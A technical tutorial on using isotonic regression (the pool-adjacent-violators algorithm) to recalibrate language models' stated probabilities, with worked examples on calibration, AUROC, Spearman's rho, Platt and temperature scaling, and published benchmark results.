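# Isotonic regression for recalibrating language-model probabilities: when it improves a ranking and when it cannot

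## Reported probabilities, calibration and ranking

Isotonic regression is a statistical method that fits a never-decreasing curve to a set of points. Analysts use it to correct the probabilities that large language models state. Suppose only 60% of the claims to which a model assigns 0.9 are true. An analyst collects some claims whose truth is known, fits the curve to them, and from then on reads the model's 0.9 as 0.6. This step, called recalibration, leaves the model unchanged. Because the curve never decreases, recalibration can give two claims with different stated probabilities the same value, but it cannot reverse their order.

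### Asking a model for a probability

A reported probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a language model gives when asked how likely something is. For example, in *Pinocchio*, a study of how to tell whether a model's answers are right, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) show the model a question and the answer it gave, then ask, "How confident are you that your answer is correct?" The model must reply with only a number from 0 to 100, which is then converted to a probability.

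Other prompts ask for a probability before the model answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ask a model how likely it is to get a question right. They supply a scale of phrases from "Almost no chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and the model reasons about its uncertainty before giving a number. The probability can also concern something other than the model's own performance. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, describe an annotation study in which 100 people read a pair of sentences and label the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The model has to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks a particular label.

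Language models also compute a probability for each token they produce, but many commercial services do not return these probabilities. Where they are available, they measure how likely a particular wording is, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For a closed model, the probability it reports in its answer is often the easiest measure of confidence to obtain.

### Two kinds of ground truth

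Scoring a reported probability requires something to compare it with, often an outcome coded as 1 if the answer was right or the event happened and 0 otherwise. Hayes and colleagues grade each response this way.

A reported probability can instead be checked against a measured frequency. In ChaosNLI, the dataset behind Woodrow and Piech's sentence-pair prompt, 100 annotators labelled every pair. For "a boy walks through the water" and "A boy walks on water", 92% of them chose "contradiction", so the right report for that label is 0.92. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares models' rates for each emotion label with human annotators' rates on 2,000 texts. Yang and colleagues measure how often the model itself answers correctly by having it attempt each question 100 times.

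A single outcome is a poor estimate of a frequency. Yang and colleagues took trivia questions that one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, had got wrong on a single attempt, and found that its success rates on them ranged from 0 to 1. Measured frequencies also have errors. With 100 attempts or 100 annotators, the standard error can be up to 0.05. With four annotators, it can reach 0.25, and the measured frequency can take only five values, so many items tie in the ground truth.

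### Scale and order

A set of reported probabilities can be right or wrong in two respects, calibration and ranking. Calibration concerns the scale. Reports are calibrated if, among the items that received the report s, the outcome occurs in a fraction s of cases. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, write this as P(Y = 1 | report = s) = s, where Y is the 0/1 outcome. They illustrate it with rain forecasts from 1920. On the 15 occasions when the forecaster gave a chance between 40% and 49%, it rained 8 times (53%). With 0/1 outcomes, miscalibration shows up only across a group of forecasts, so no single one of these was wrong.

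Ranking concerns whether more likely items received higher probabilities. The five invented questions below show how much calibration and ranking can differ. The second column gives the model's true success rate on each question, and the other columns give two sets of probabilities it might have reported.

| Question | Success rate | Inflated reports | Shuffled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
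| B | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The inflated reports rank all five questions correctly, but every probability is too high, by 0.40 on average. The shuffled reports are perfectly calibrated because the questions marked 0.40 have an average success rate of 0.40, and likewise at 0.50 and 0.60. They still rank B above D, even though the model succeeds on D more than twice as often.

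Someone who knew the success rates could completely repair the inflated reports by relabelling them, reading 0.82 as 0.10, 0.86 as 0.30, and so on up the list. No relabelling can separate A from D in the shuffled reports, because both carry the same number. Calibration does limit how badly reports can rank items, because the group with the higher number always has the higher average success rate. Any errors of order are therefore between individual items.

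### Measuring order, and what happens to ties

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It suits ground truth that takes many values, and Yang and colleagues use it for their success rates.

For the shuffled reports the calculation goes as follows. By success rate, questions A to E have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. By report, A and D tie for the two lowest places, and tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy, so each gets 1.5. C gets 3, while B and E get 4.5 each. Subtracting the mean rank of 3 leaves deviations of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for the success rates and −1.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, 1.5 for the reports. Multiply the deviations pair by pair and add them up: the sum is 3. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares,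 which are 10 and 9:

ρ = 3 / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.32

The two ties have a large effect on this figure. With the rest of the ranking unchanged, ρ would have been 0.60 if the reports had put D slightly above A and E slightly above B, and 0 if they had put both pairs in the opposite order.

For 0/1 outcomes the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of true/false pairs in which the true item has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. If the model now attempts each question once and gets A and B wrong and C, D and E right, there are six pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In the shuffled reports, C and E are both higher than A, so those two pairs count fully. C and D are both lower than B, so those two count as zero. D ties with A, and E ties with B, for half a point each. The total is 3 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.50, which is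 the average for random guessing. The same reports would score 0.33 if ties counted as zero and 0.67 if they counted fully.

### Measuring scale

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between reported probability and observed frequency. Since few items share the same reported probability, analysts usually group items into bins by reported probability, take the gap between the average reported probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items. In a worked example by Silva Filho and colleagues with 30 items and five bins, one bin holds seven items with an average reported probability of 0.77, but two of the seven were positive. The bin's gap is 0.48, and after weighting it accounts for more than half of the ECE of 0.19.

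Published ECE figures can mislead because ECE changes with the number of bins, and because a forecaster can bring it to zero by reporting the overall average outcome for every item, which does not rank the items.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the ground truth, so lower is better. It depends on both the scale and the order of the reports. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, therefore warns that a model with a lower Brier score can be worse calibrated if it separates the cases better. The table compares the two invented sets of reports with a forecaster who always answers 0.50. AUROC uses the single attempts, and the other measures use the success rates.

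| Measure | Inflated reports | Shuffled reports | Always 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.32 | undefined |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The inflated reports have the best ranking and the worst Brier score. Their entire Brier score comes from the scale of the probabilities, so recalibration could in principle remove it. The shuffled reports have a Brier score of 0.07, none of which comes from the scale.

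Brier scores computed against success rates are not comparable with those computed against single 0/1 outcomes. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected score against single outcomes exceeds the score against success rates by exactly the average variance of the outcomes. For the five questions, that variance is 0.17, so a model that reported every success rate perfectly would still have an expected Brier score of 0.17 against single attempts.

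### Which uses need which property

Some uses of reported probabilities depend only on their order. A team that can check a limited number of answers should start with those the model is least sure of, whether the lowest probability is 0.82 or 0.10. Hayes and colleagues simulated this kind of review with scores from Pinocchio, a small model they trained to judge other models' answers. To reach 95% accuracy overall, the simulated reviewers had to check 79% of the answers when they took the lowest scores first, and all of them when they went in random order. Picking the best label for a text also depends only on order, so Woodrow and Piech evaluate their scores with Spearman's ρ.

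Thresholds and expected costs depend on the scale of the probabilities. If acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as discarding a right one, acting only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8 minimises the expected cost. All five inflated reports exceed 0.8, but only the answer to question E is actually that likely to be right. One could find a better cut-off by trial on labelled data, but Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the search must be repeated whenever the costs change, while calibrated probabilities work for any costs.

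An error in a reported probability can also grow in a forecast over several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and four attempts, this is 34%. Someone who believes a reported probability of 0.3 for the same problem will expect 76% and budget accordingly.

### How far off stated probabilities are

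Hayes and colleagues measured the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 on 1,953 responses from 20 benchmarks. The ECE was 0.299, so stated confidence differed from observed accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. The Brier score was 0.326, worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would have scored. The AUROC was 0.610, so stated confidence still ranked correct responses above incorrect ones somewhat more often than chance. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and strong models often fail on these benchmarks, which leaves plenty of room for overconfidence. But *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) also reports high ECEs, between 0.29 and 0.43, for the stated confidence of four models on a dataset about the formality of texts.

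The size of the calibration error depends heavily on the questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had an ECE of only 0.005 on a set of competition mathematics problems, where it was right 96% of the time. On a set of hard factual questions, where it was right 4% of the time, its ECE was 0.36. High confidence was appropriate for the mathematics problems but not for the factual questions. Yet the model ranked the questions within each set about equally well, with ρ at 0.36 for the mathematics problems and 0.33 for the factual questions.

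Spearman's ρ and AUROC depend only on order, so recalibration cannot change either of them if it always gives a higher reported probability a higher corrected value. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve, normally meets this condition, and in Hayes and colleagues' test it left the AUROC at 0.610. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items either, but in the same test it raised the AUROC to 0.644. Woodrow and Piech found that recalibrating two probabilities before combining them into one score raised that score's ρ from 0.47 to 0.67.

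## How to fit the isotonic map

To fit the map, an analyst needs a development set: a small collection of items for which both the model's report and the ground truth are available. It has to be separate from the test set that later shows how well the map works. Let s_i be the report for item i and y_i its outcome, 0 or 1. Isotonic regression finds the function f that minimises

Σ (f(s_i) − y_i)²

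among all functions that never decrease, meaning that f(s_i) ≤ f(s_j) whenever s_i ≤ s_j. Divided by the number of items, this sum is the Brier score of the recalibrated reports. The fit therefore has the lowest Brier score that any relabelling can reach on the development set without reversing the order of two items. Without the rule about order, f could copy the outcome of every item that has a report of its own. The score would then be perfect, and the map would be useless for new items.

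The fitted values depend on the order of the reports, not their size, as Brümmer and du Preez (2013) point out in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*. Raising a model's highest report from 0.95 to 0.99 would not change that item's fitted value. An analyst can therefore use percentages, or phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", as long as the phrases have a clear order.

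### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard way to compute the fit is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV). It works with blocks, which are runs of neighbouring reports that share one fitted value.

1. Sort the items by report. Make each item a block of its own, with its outcome as the block's value.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks in which the one with the lower reports has the higher value. Merge them, and give the merged block the mean outcome of all its items.
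3. Repeat step 2 until the values no longer decrease anywhere.

The table shows the algorithm at work on eight invented items.

| Report | Outcome | After first merge | After second merge | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
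| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first outcomes out of order are the 1 at 0.30 and the 0 at 0.50. Merging these two items gives them the value 1/2. That is still higher than the 0 at 0.60, so that item joins the block and the value falls to 1/3. The outcomes at 0.70 and 0.80 are also out of order, so those items merge at 1/2. After these three merges, the values never decrease, and the Brier score on these items has dropped from 0.232 to 0.146.

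Starting with the pair at 0.70 and 0.80 would have produced the same blocks. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC convex hull*, note that the order of the merges never matters, because the problem has only one solution. A formula also gives this solution and is useful for checking a single value. To find the value for the report 0.60, consider every run of consecutive items that includes it. For each possible starting point, find the end point that gives the lowest mean outcome, then take the highest of these lowest means. Runs starting at 0.10 have a lowest mean of 1/4, runs starting at 0.30 have 1/3, and runs starting at 0.50 or 0.60 have 0. The highest is 1/3, as in the table. PAV is much faster than the formula on large datasets, because an efficient version takes time proportional to the number of items once they are sorted.

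Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) described the algorithm in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. They considered a series of experiments, each with its own number of trials and successes, where the order of the success probabilities is known from theory. Whenever two neighbouring success rates were in the wrong order, they replaced both with the combined successes divided by the combined trials. They proved that this gives the maximum likelihood estimates, which are the ordered probabilities that make the observed results most likely.

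Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) introduced isotonic regression for calibrating classifier outputs in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*. They tried it on naive Bayes and support vector machines, with tasks such as direct marketing and digit recognition. The method works with any classifier that ranks examples, so it works unchanged with a language model that states probabilities, since those probabilities also rank examples.

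### Why each block gets its mean outcome

The best single value c for a block is its mean outcome, because the mean minimizes the sum of (c − y_i)². If two blocks are in the wrong order, they should share a value. To see why, suppose the lower block has mean outcome a, the upper block has a smaller mean b, and we assign them values u and v, with u < v. If u is below a, raising u slightly reduces the error. Otherwise, v is above b, and lowering v slightly reduces the error. The best allowed values are therefore equal, and the best common value is the mean outcome of all the items in both blocks.

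Using block means also makes the fit perfectly calibrated on its own data. In the example, one of the three items with the value 1/3 came true, as did one of the two with the value 1/2 and both items with the value 1. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that the calibration error on the fitted data is always zero. The fitted values average 0.50, the share of items that came true, while the eight raw reports average 0.61.

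This zero ECE follows from arithmetic and would appear even if the reports were random numbers. An isotonic map's ECE is therefore evidence of good calibration only if the analyst computes it on items not used to fit the map. The fitted value of 0 for a report of 0.10 comes from a single item.

### One fit for every scoring rule

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Brümmer and du Preez prove that the PAV solution is optimal for a broad family of proper scoring rules that includes both, so analysts do not have to choose between them when fitting an isotonic map. On the eight items, the PAV fit lowers log loss from 0.63 to 0.41.

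The family also includes the loss from decisions made with a fixed threshold. Suppose acting on a wrong answer incurs a loss of 2 and passing over a right one incurs a loss of 3. Acting then has the lower expected loss when the probability of being right exceeds 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. With the raw reports, the analyst acts on six of the eight answers, three of them wrong, and passes over the right answer at 0.30, for a total loss of 9. With the fitted values, the analyst acts on only the top four, one of them wrong, and again passes over the answer at 0.30. The total loss is 5, and no other cut-off on these reports gives a lower one.

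### Preparing the development set

The development set should resemble the items on which the analyst will use the map, and it should not give the model an advantage. scikit-learn's guide to calibration explains that ordinary classifiers do better on their training data than on new data, so a map fitted to the training data gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Users of a language model seldom train it, but they can create the same problem by choosing a prompt because it worked well on certain items and then fitting the map to those items. A public benchmark is also risky if the model saw the answers in training. When several models answer the same question, all their responses should go into the same set. Hayes and colleagues split their data this way to keep near-identical items out of different sets.

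The targets need not be 0/1 outcomes. If annotators or repeated attempts supply a frequency for each item, that frequency can replace y_i, and a block's value becomes the mean frequency of its items. This gives exactly the same map as entering each label separately if every item has the same number of labels, or if each item is weighted by its number of labels. Weighting by number of labels can give heavily labelled items too much influence, however, because items with the same report differ in their true frequencies, and a hundred labels on one item provide little information about the others. If the numbers of labels are very unequal, it is reasonable to cap the weights.

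Weights can also correct for a development set with an unrepresentative share of right answers. Suppose an analyst collects equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although the model is right 80% of the time in use. Each right answer should have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each wrong one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The fitted value for a block with one right answer and two wrong ones then rises from 1/3 to 1.6/(1.6 + 0.8) = 2/3.

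The analyst does not need to refit the map, because weights of this kind leave the blocks unchanged and multiply the odds of every block by the same factor, here 4. This follows from a proof by Brümmer and du Preez. The correction works only if the right answers in the development set are typical of right answers in general, and the wrong answers are typical of wrong answers in general.

### Repeated reports

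The eight reports in the example are all different, which is unrealistic for a language model. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how the choice of scale affects stated confidence, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly round numbers, and its three most common values made up more than 78% of its responses.

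Items with the same reported probability must get the same fitted value, so the analyst should combine them before running PAV. Otherwise the result depends on how the software sorted them. If three items at 0.90 have the outcomes 0, 1 and 1 in that order, PAV finds no violation and returns 0 for the first and 1 for the others, but a map cannot send 0.90 to both values. The analyst should instead start with one entry at 0.90 that has the value 2/3 and the weight 3. Ayer and colleagues stated the problem in this form, with a number of successes and a number of trials at each level.

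When entries merge, each is weighted by its number of items. Suppose the model is right on 24 of 40 items at 0.80 (60%) and on 4 of 10 items at 0.90 (40%). The merged value is 28/50 = 0.56, not the 0.50 from averaging the two percentages. scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* combines repeated reports automatically, but a hand-written PAV routine needs code for this step.

### Applying the map to new reports

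PAV assigns values only to the reports in the development set. Suppose a new item has a report of 0.65, and the nearest known reports are 0.60, with a fitted value of 1/3, and 0.70, with a fitted value of 1/2. A staircase gives 0.65 the value of the nearest known report below it, which is 1/3. scikit-learn instead draws a straight line between the two known points, which gives 0.42. The straight line gives new reports of 0.62 and 0.68 different values (0.37 and 0.47), but any two reports between 0.30 and 0.60 still tie at 1/3. The choice matters little when a model's reports are limited to a few round numbers, because the development set will already contain almost all of them.

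By default, scikit-learn returns a missing value for a reported probability outside the range of the development set, such as 0.98 in the example. With `out_of_bounds="clip"`, it uses the fitted value at the nearest end point, which is sensible for probabilities. The `increasing` setting, which determines the map's direction, should stay at `True`. With `"auto"`, scikit-learn chooses the direction from the sign of the Spearman correlation in the development set. That sign can be negative by chance in a small sample, and the map would then reverse the ranking.

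Fitted values of exactly 0 and 1 also need attention. With 0/1 outcomes and no repeated reports, the bottom block has the value 0 whenever the lowest-ranked item turned out false, and the top block has the value 1 whenever the highest-ranked item turned out true. In the example, a single false item causes the map to assign a probability of 0 to every later report of 0.10. If an item with such a report comes true, its log loss is infinite, and any other score that takes the logarithm of the recalibrated probability fails in the same way.

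The usual remedy, which Silva Filho and colleagues describe, is to replace 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. In scikit-learn, `y_min` and `y_max` set these bounds. If an event occurs that the map had given probability 0, it adds 4.6 to the total log loss at ε = 0.01 and 13.8 at ε = 0.000001. A block of two or three items is too little evidence for the smaller ε.

Berta and colleagues use Laplace smoothing instead, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each block. The four blocks in the example become 1/3, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/4. These values are more believable for such small blocks, and the smallest blocks move the most. But smoothing can put blocks of unequal size in the wrong order. A block with no successes in one trial rises to 1/3, while the block above it, with one success in ten trials, rises to 1/6. When this happens, the analyst has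 to run PAV again on the smoothed values.

### Platt and temperature scaling

Unlike isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling fix the general shape of the map in advance. Both are easiest to describe with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. For a single stated probability s, the recalibrated value f satisfies:

- temperature scaling: logit(f) = logit(s)/T
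- Platt scaling: logit(f) = a · logit(s) + b

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. A value above 1 pulls all reports towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes them away from it. A report of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and no other report can cross it.

Platt scaling has a second parameter, b, which shifts all the logits up or down. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the Platt fit for one group of decisions by a model called Laya had a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45. This fit maps a confidence of 0.999 to 0.78, 0.9 to 0.52 and 0.5 to 0.39. The order stays the same as long as the slope is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

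The five inflated reports from the previous section show how much the extra freedom helps. Below, we fit each method to the true success rates, minimizing log loss for temperature and Platt scaling.

| Inflated report | Success rate | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
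| 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Parameters | | 1 | 2 | 5 fitted values |

Temperature scaling fails here because every report is above 0.5 and it cannot move any of them below 0.5, even for a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time. Platt scaling comes close with a slope of 1.78 and an intercept of −4.18. Isotonic regression reproduces the accuracy rates exactly because they already rise with the reports. It has no fixed number of parameters because the data determine how many blocks there are, up to the number of distinct reports.

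Isotonic regression can also fit shapes that temperature and Platt scaling cannot. If a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, but 95% of the time when it reports 0.99, the right map is flat and then jumps. Temperature and Platt maps are straight lines on the logit scale, so they cannot be flat in one region and steep in another. Beta calibration, which has three parameters, can bend the curve differently near 0 and near 1, but it cannot produce a plateau followed by a jump. If answers marked 0.6 are right more often than answers marked 0.8, no increasing map can fit that pattern, so isotonic regression gives both groups their combined accuracy.

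Platt scaling of stated probabilities requires two precautions that isotonic regression does not. First, Silva Filho and colleagues warn against applying the S-shaped curve to the probabilities themselves instead of their logits. Overconfident reports that lie too close to both 0 and 1 need a curve that is steep at the ends and flat in the middle, and an S-curve has the opposite shape. In their simulations, Platt scaling applied directly to the probabilities did little for an overconfident classifier. Second, reports of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so the analyst has to move them slightly inwards before fitting, for instance to 0.01 and 0.99.

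In published tests on language models, isotonic regression has not consistently outperformed Platt scaling, despite being more flexible. On the stated confidence that Hayes and colleagues collected, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling (0.009 against 0.034), but their Brier scores were almost the same (0.231 and 0.232).

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares the methods on the stated confidence of two small models, fitting each map on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in all four combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, the raw ECE of 0.568 fell to 0.008 with Platt scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression, and 0.302 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling cannot bring high stated confidence below 0.5, so a model that is right about 20% of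 the time would be left with an ECE of about 0.3.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) likewise found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 in ECE. Replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling raised the ECE by up to 0.19. Much of the error in these tests seems to come from probabilities that are too high overall, which a shift and a change of slope can correct. Isotonic regression is more useful when the error has a less regular shape and the development set is large enough to show it.

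## What one map does to the ranking of one score

An isotonic map can change a ranking only by giving two items with different reported probabilities the same fitted value. AUROC gives each true/false pair one point if it is ordered correctly, half a point if it is tied, and zero if it is ordered wrongly, so a tie helps only when the model had the pair in the wrong order and hurts when the order was right.

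### Ties that help and ties that hurt

Four of the eight items from the previous section are true and four are false, which makes 16 true/false pairs. The raw reports put the true item higher in 12 of them, for an AUROC of 0.75. The other four pairs are in the wrong order. The true item at 0.30 is below the false ones at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and the true item at 0.70 is below the false one at 0.80.

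The isotonic fit maps 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 to 1/3, and 0.70 and 0.80 to 1/2. Three of the four misordered pairs become ties, which each count as half a correct pair. The fourth stays misordered because 0.30 and 0.80 are in different blocks. The score rises to 13.5 out of 16, or 0.844. Reversing the three tied pairs would have raised it to 15 out of 16, or 0.94, but an isotonic map cannot reverse the order of a pair.

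The same arithmetic works for any block. Let c be the share of the newly tied true/false pairs that the raw reports had in the right order. Then:

change in AUROC = (0.5 − c) × (newly tied pairs / all true/false pairs)

Pairs that stay untied contribute the same amount as before. In the example, c is 0 and three of the 16 pairs are newly tied, so the gain is 0.5 × 3/16 = 0.094.

On the development set, c never exceeds 0.5. PAV merges two blocks only when the lower one has the higher mean outcome, so however a finished block is cut in two, the lower part has a mean outcome at least as high as the upper part. True items therefore tend to sit low in the block. The raw order inside it is no better than chance, so tying the items cannot lower the AUROC.

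This guarantee does not extend to new items. Suppose the model reports 0.35 for a new false item and 0.55 for a new true one, which orders them correctly. The map gives both items 1/3 because both reports fall between 0.30 and 0.60, so the AUROC for this pair drops from 1 to 0.5. The block that ties them exists only because one item at 0.30 happened to be true.

Larger development sets can mislead in the same way. The model from the previous section was right on 24 of 40 items at 0.80 and on 4 of 10 items at 0.90. The raw reports order only 31% of the true/false pairs across these two levels correctly, so merging the levels helps on the development set. But the accuracies differ by 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 17, so the dip could easily be chance. If answers at 0.90 are right 70% of the time in the long run, the raw order is correct for 61% of such pairs, and merging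 the levels lowers AUROC on them by 11 points.

### The ROC convex hull

The ROC curve shows how much AUROC can rise on the development set, since the area under it is the AUROC. The curve has one point for each possible cut-off. The horizontal axis gives the share of false items above the cut-off, and the vertical axis gives the share of true items above it. As the cut-off falls from the highest reported probability to the lowest, the curve goes from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving up for each true item and right for each false one. Where false items outrank true ones, the curve runs flat before it climbs, which leaves a dent.

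The convex hull of the curve fills these dents with straight lines, like a string stretched over the top. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil showed that calibration with PAV is equivalent to this construction. Berta and colleagues gave a formal proof that the ROC curve of the isotonic fit is the convex hull of the original curve. For the eight items, the hull has four straight segments, one for each fitted value:

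| Reports | True items | False items | Slope of segment | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 2 | 0 | vertical | 1 |
| 0.70 and 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The example has equal numbers of true and false items, so each slope equals the odds of the fitted value. A fitted value of 1/3 has odds of 1 to 2, so the slope is 1/2. With unequal numbers, each slope is the odds multiplied by a constant.

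The proof by Berta and colleagues starts from a different plot, which shows the running count of true items against the running count of all items, going from the lowest report to the highest. The isotonic values are the slopes of the highest convex curve that fits underneath this plot. Changing the axes to shares of true and false items turns the plot into the ROC curve, and the convex curve into its convex hull.

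The convex hull limits the gain because it adds no new cut-offs. Each of its corners is a point on the original ROC curve, so a user of the raw reports could already reach it. That user could also reach any point on a straight segment by choosing at random between the cut-offs at its two ends. The gain in AUROC is the area between the original curve and its hull, so the gain is zero if the curve is already concave, however badly calibrated the reports are.

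This limit also protects against overfitting. Berta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two classes of the Covertype dataset and recalibrated it with isotonic regression and, separately, with bins that did not have to preserve order. Adding more unrestricted bins kept improving the fit to the calibration data but made the loss on test data worse. The isotonic fit stopped adding bins at about the point where its test loss was lowest.

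Their paper describes isotonic regression as improving or preserving AUROC, but the theorem holds only on the data used for the fit. With unlimited labelled data from the same source, it would also hold on new items. Any loss of AUROC on new items therefore arises because the development set is small and some blocks form by chance, or because the new items differ from those in the development set.

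### When no ranking is left

If items with higher reported probabilities are true less often throughout the development set, PAV pools all the items into one block. For example, if the items at 0.6 and 0.7 are true and those at 0.8 and 0.9 are false, PAV gives all four the value 1/2. The AUROC rises from 0 to 0.5, the ECE on these items falls to 0, and Spearman's ρ becomes undefined because all the recalibrated values are equal.

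The raw reports separated the true items from the false ones perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Subtracting each report from 1 would have given an AUROC of 1. Isotonic regression discards that information because it assumes that higher reports mean higher probabilities. An analyst should therefore count the distinct fitted values before using a map. A single value may mean that the reports contain no information, or that someone coded the outcomes backwards.

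More often, a map is flat over only part of its input range. If the largest block covers reports from 0.8 to 1 and 90% of the model's answers have reports in that range, the map removes most of the ranking even though it takes several other values elsewhere.

### Why Spearman's ρ behaves differently

Ties can raise ρ even when they correct no errors. They reduce the spread of the ranks, which shrinks the divisor in the formula for ρ. If the order inside a block was pure noise, the sum of products stays about the same, so ρ rises.

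If the reports start out without ties, a block that holds a share w of the items removes about w³ of the variance of the ranks. A block with half the items removes one eighth, which raises ρ by 7%, for example from 0.30 to 0.32. Ten equal blocks together remove only 1%, which raises ρ by 0.5%. AUROC would not change on average in either case, so a small rise in ρ after isotonic regression is weak evidence that the ranking has improved.

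Ties can also lower ρ on the development set itself when the ground truth is a frequency. Isotonic regression minimises squared error, so its fit depends on the size of the frequencies as well as their order. For example, six questions in order of increasing report might have success rates of 0.90, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. The reports order 10 of the 15 pairs correctly, and ρ is 0.14. The first success rate is so much higher than the others that PAV merges all six questions into one block at 0.25, which removes the ranking.

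### Twenty-one comparisons before and after

Yang and colleagues provide the broadest test of these effects on language models. They compared three models' stated chances of answering each question correctly with their actual success rates. The seven datasets cover factual knowledge (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME) and exam questions (MMLU and GPQA). The researchers fitted isotonic regression on separate training questions, ranging from 348 for GPQA to about 12,000 for MATH-500. The table gives ρ on the test questions before and after recalibration.

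| Dataset | Test questions | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 0.342 → 0.344 | 0.320 → 0.319 | 0.667 → 0.668 |
| SimpleQA | 1,000 | 0.098 → 0.093 | 0.023 → 0.035 | 0.329 → 0.325 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.129 → 0.133 | 0.061 → 0.064 | 0.253 → 0.251 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.148 → 0.158 | 0.195 → 0.189 | 0.357 → 0.356 |
| AIME | 90 | 0.401 → 0.359 | 0.130 → 0.168 | 0.724 → 0.725 |
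| MMLU | 1,000 | 0.171 → 0.170 | 0.308 → 0.307 | 0.506 → 0.508 |
| GPQA | 198 | 0.155 → 0.169 | 0.083 → 0.081 | 0.583 → 0.591 |

The correlation rose in 11 cases and fell in 10. It changed by no more than 0.01 in 17 of the 21 cases, and its average went from 0.285 to 0.286. The average ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.04. ECE rose in only two cases, both with a raw ECE below 0.015. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the ECE fell from 0.549 to 0.021 while ρ stayed close to zero. The map lowered the probabilities to match the model's very low accuracy on these questions, but they still did not separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

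The two largest changes are both on AIME, a mathematics competition, and they go in opposite directions. With only 90 test questions, a single value of ρ has a standard error of about 0.1. The development set also contained older problems, from 1983 to 2023, while the test problems were from 2024 to 2026. After recalibration, the ECE on AIME was still 0.16 for Olmo and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, so the map did not fit the newer problems well.

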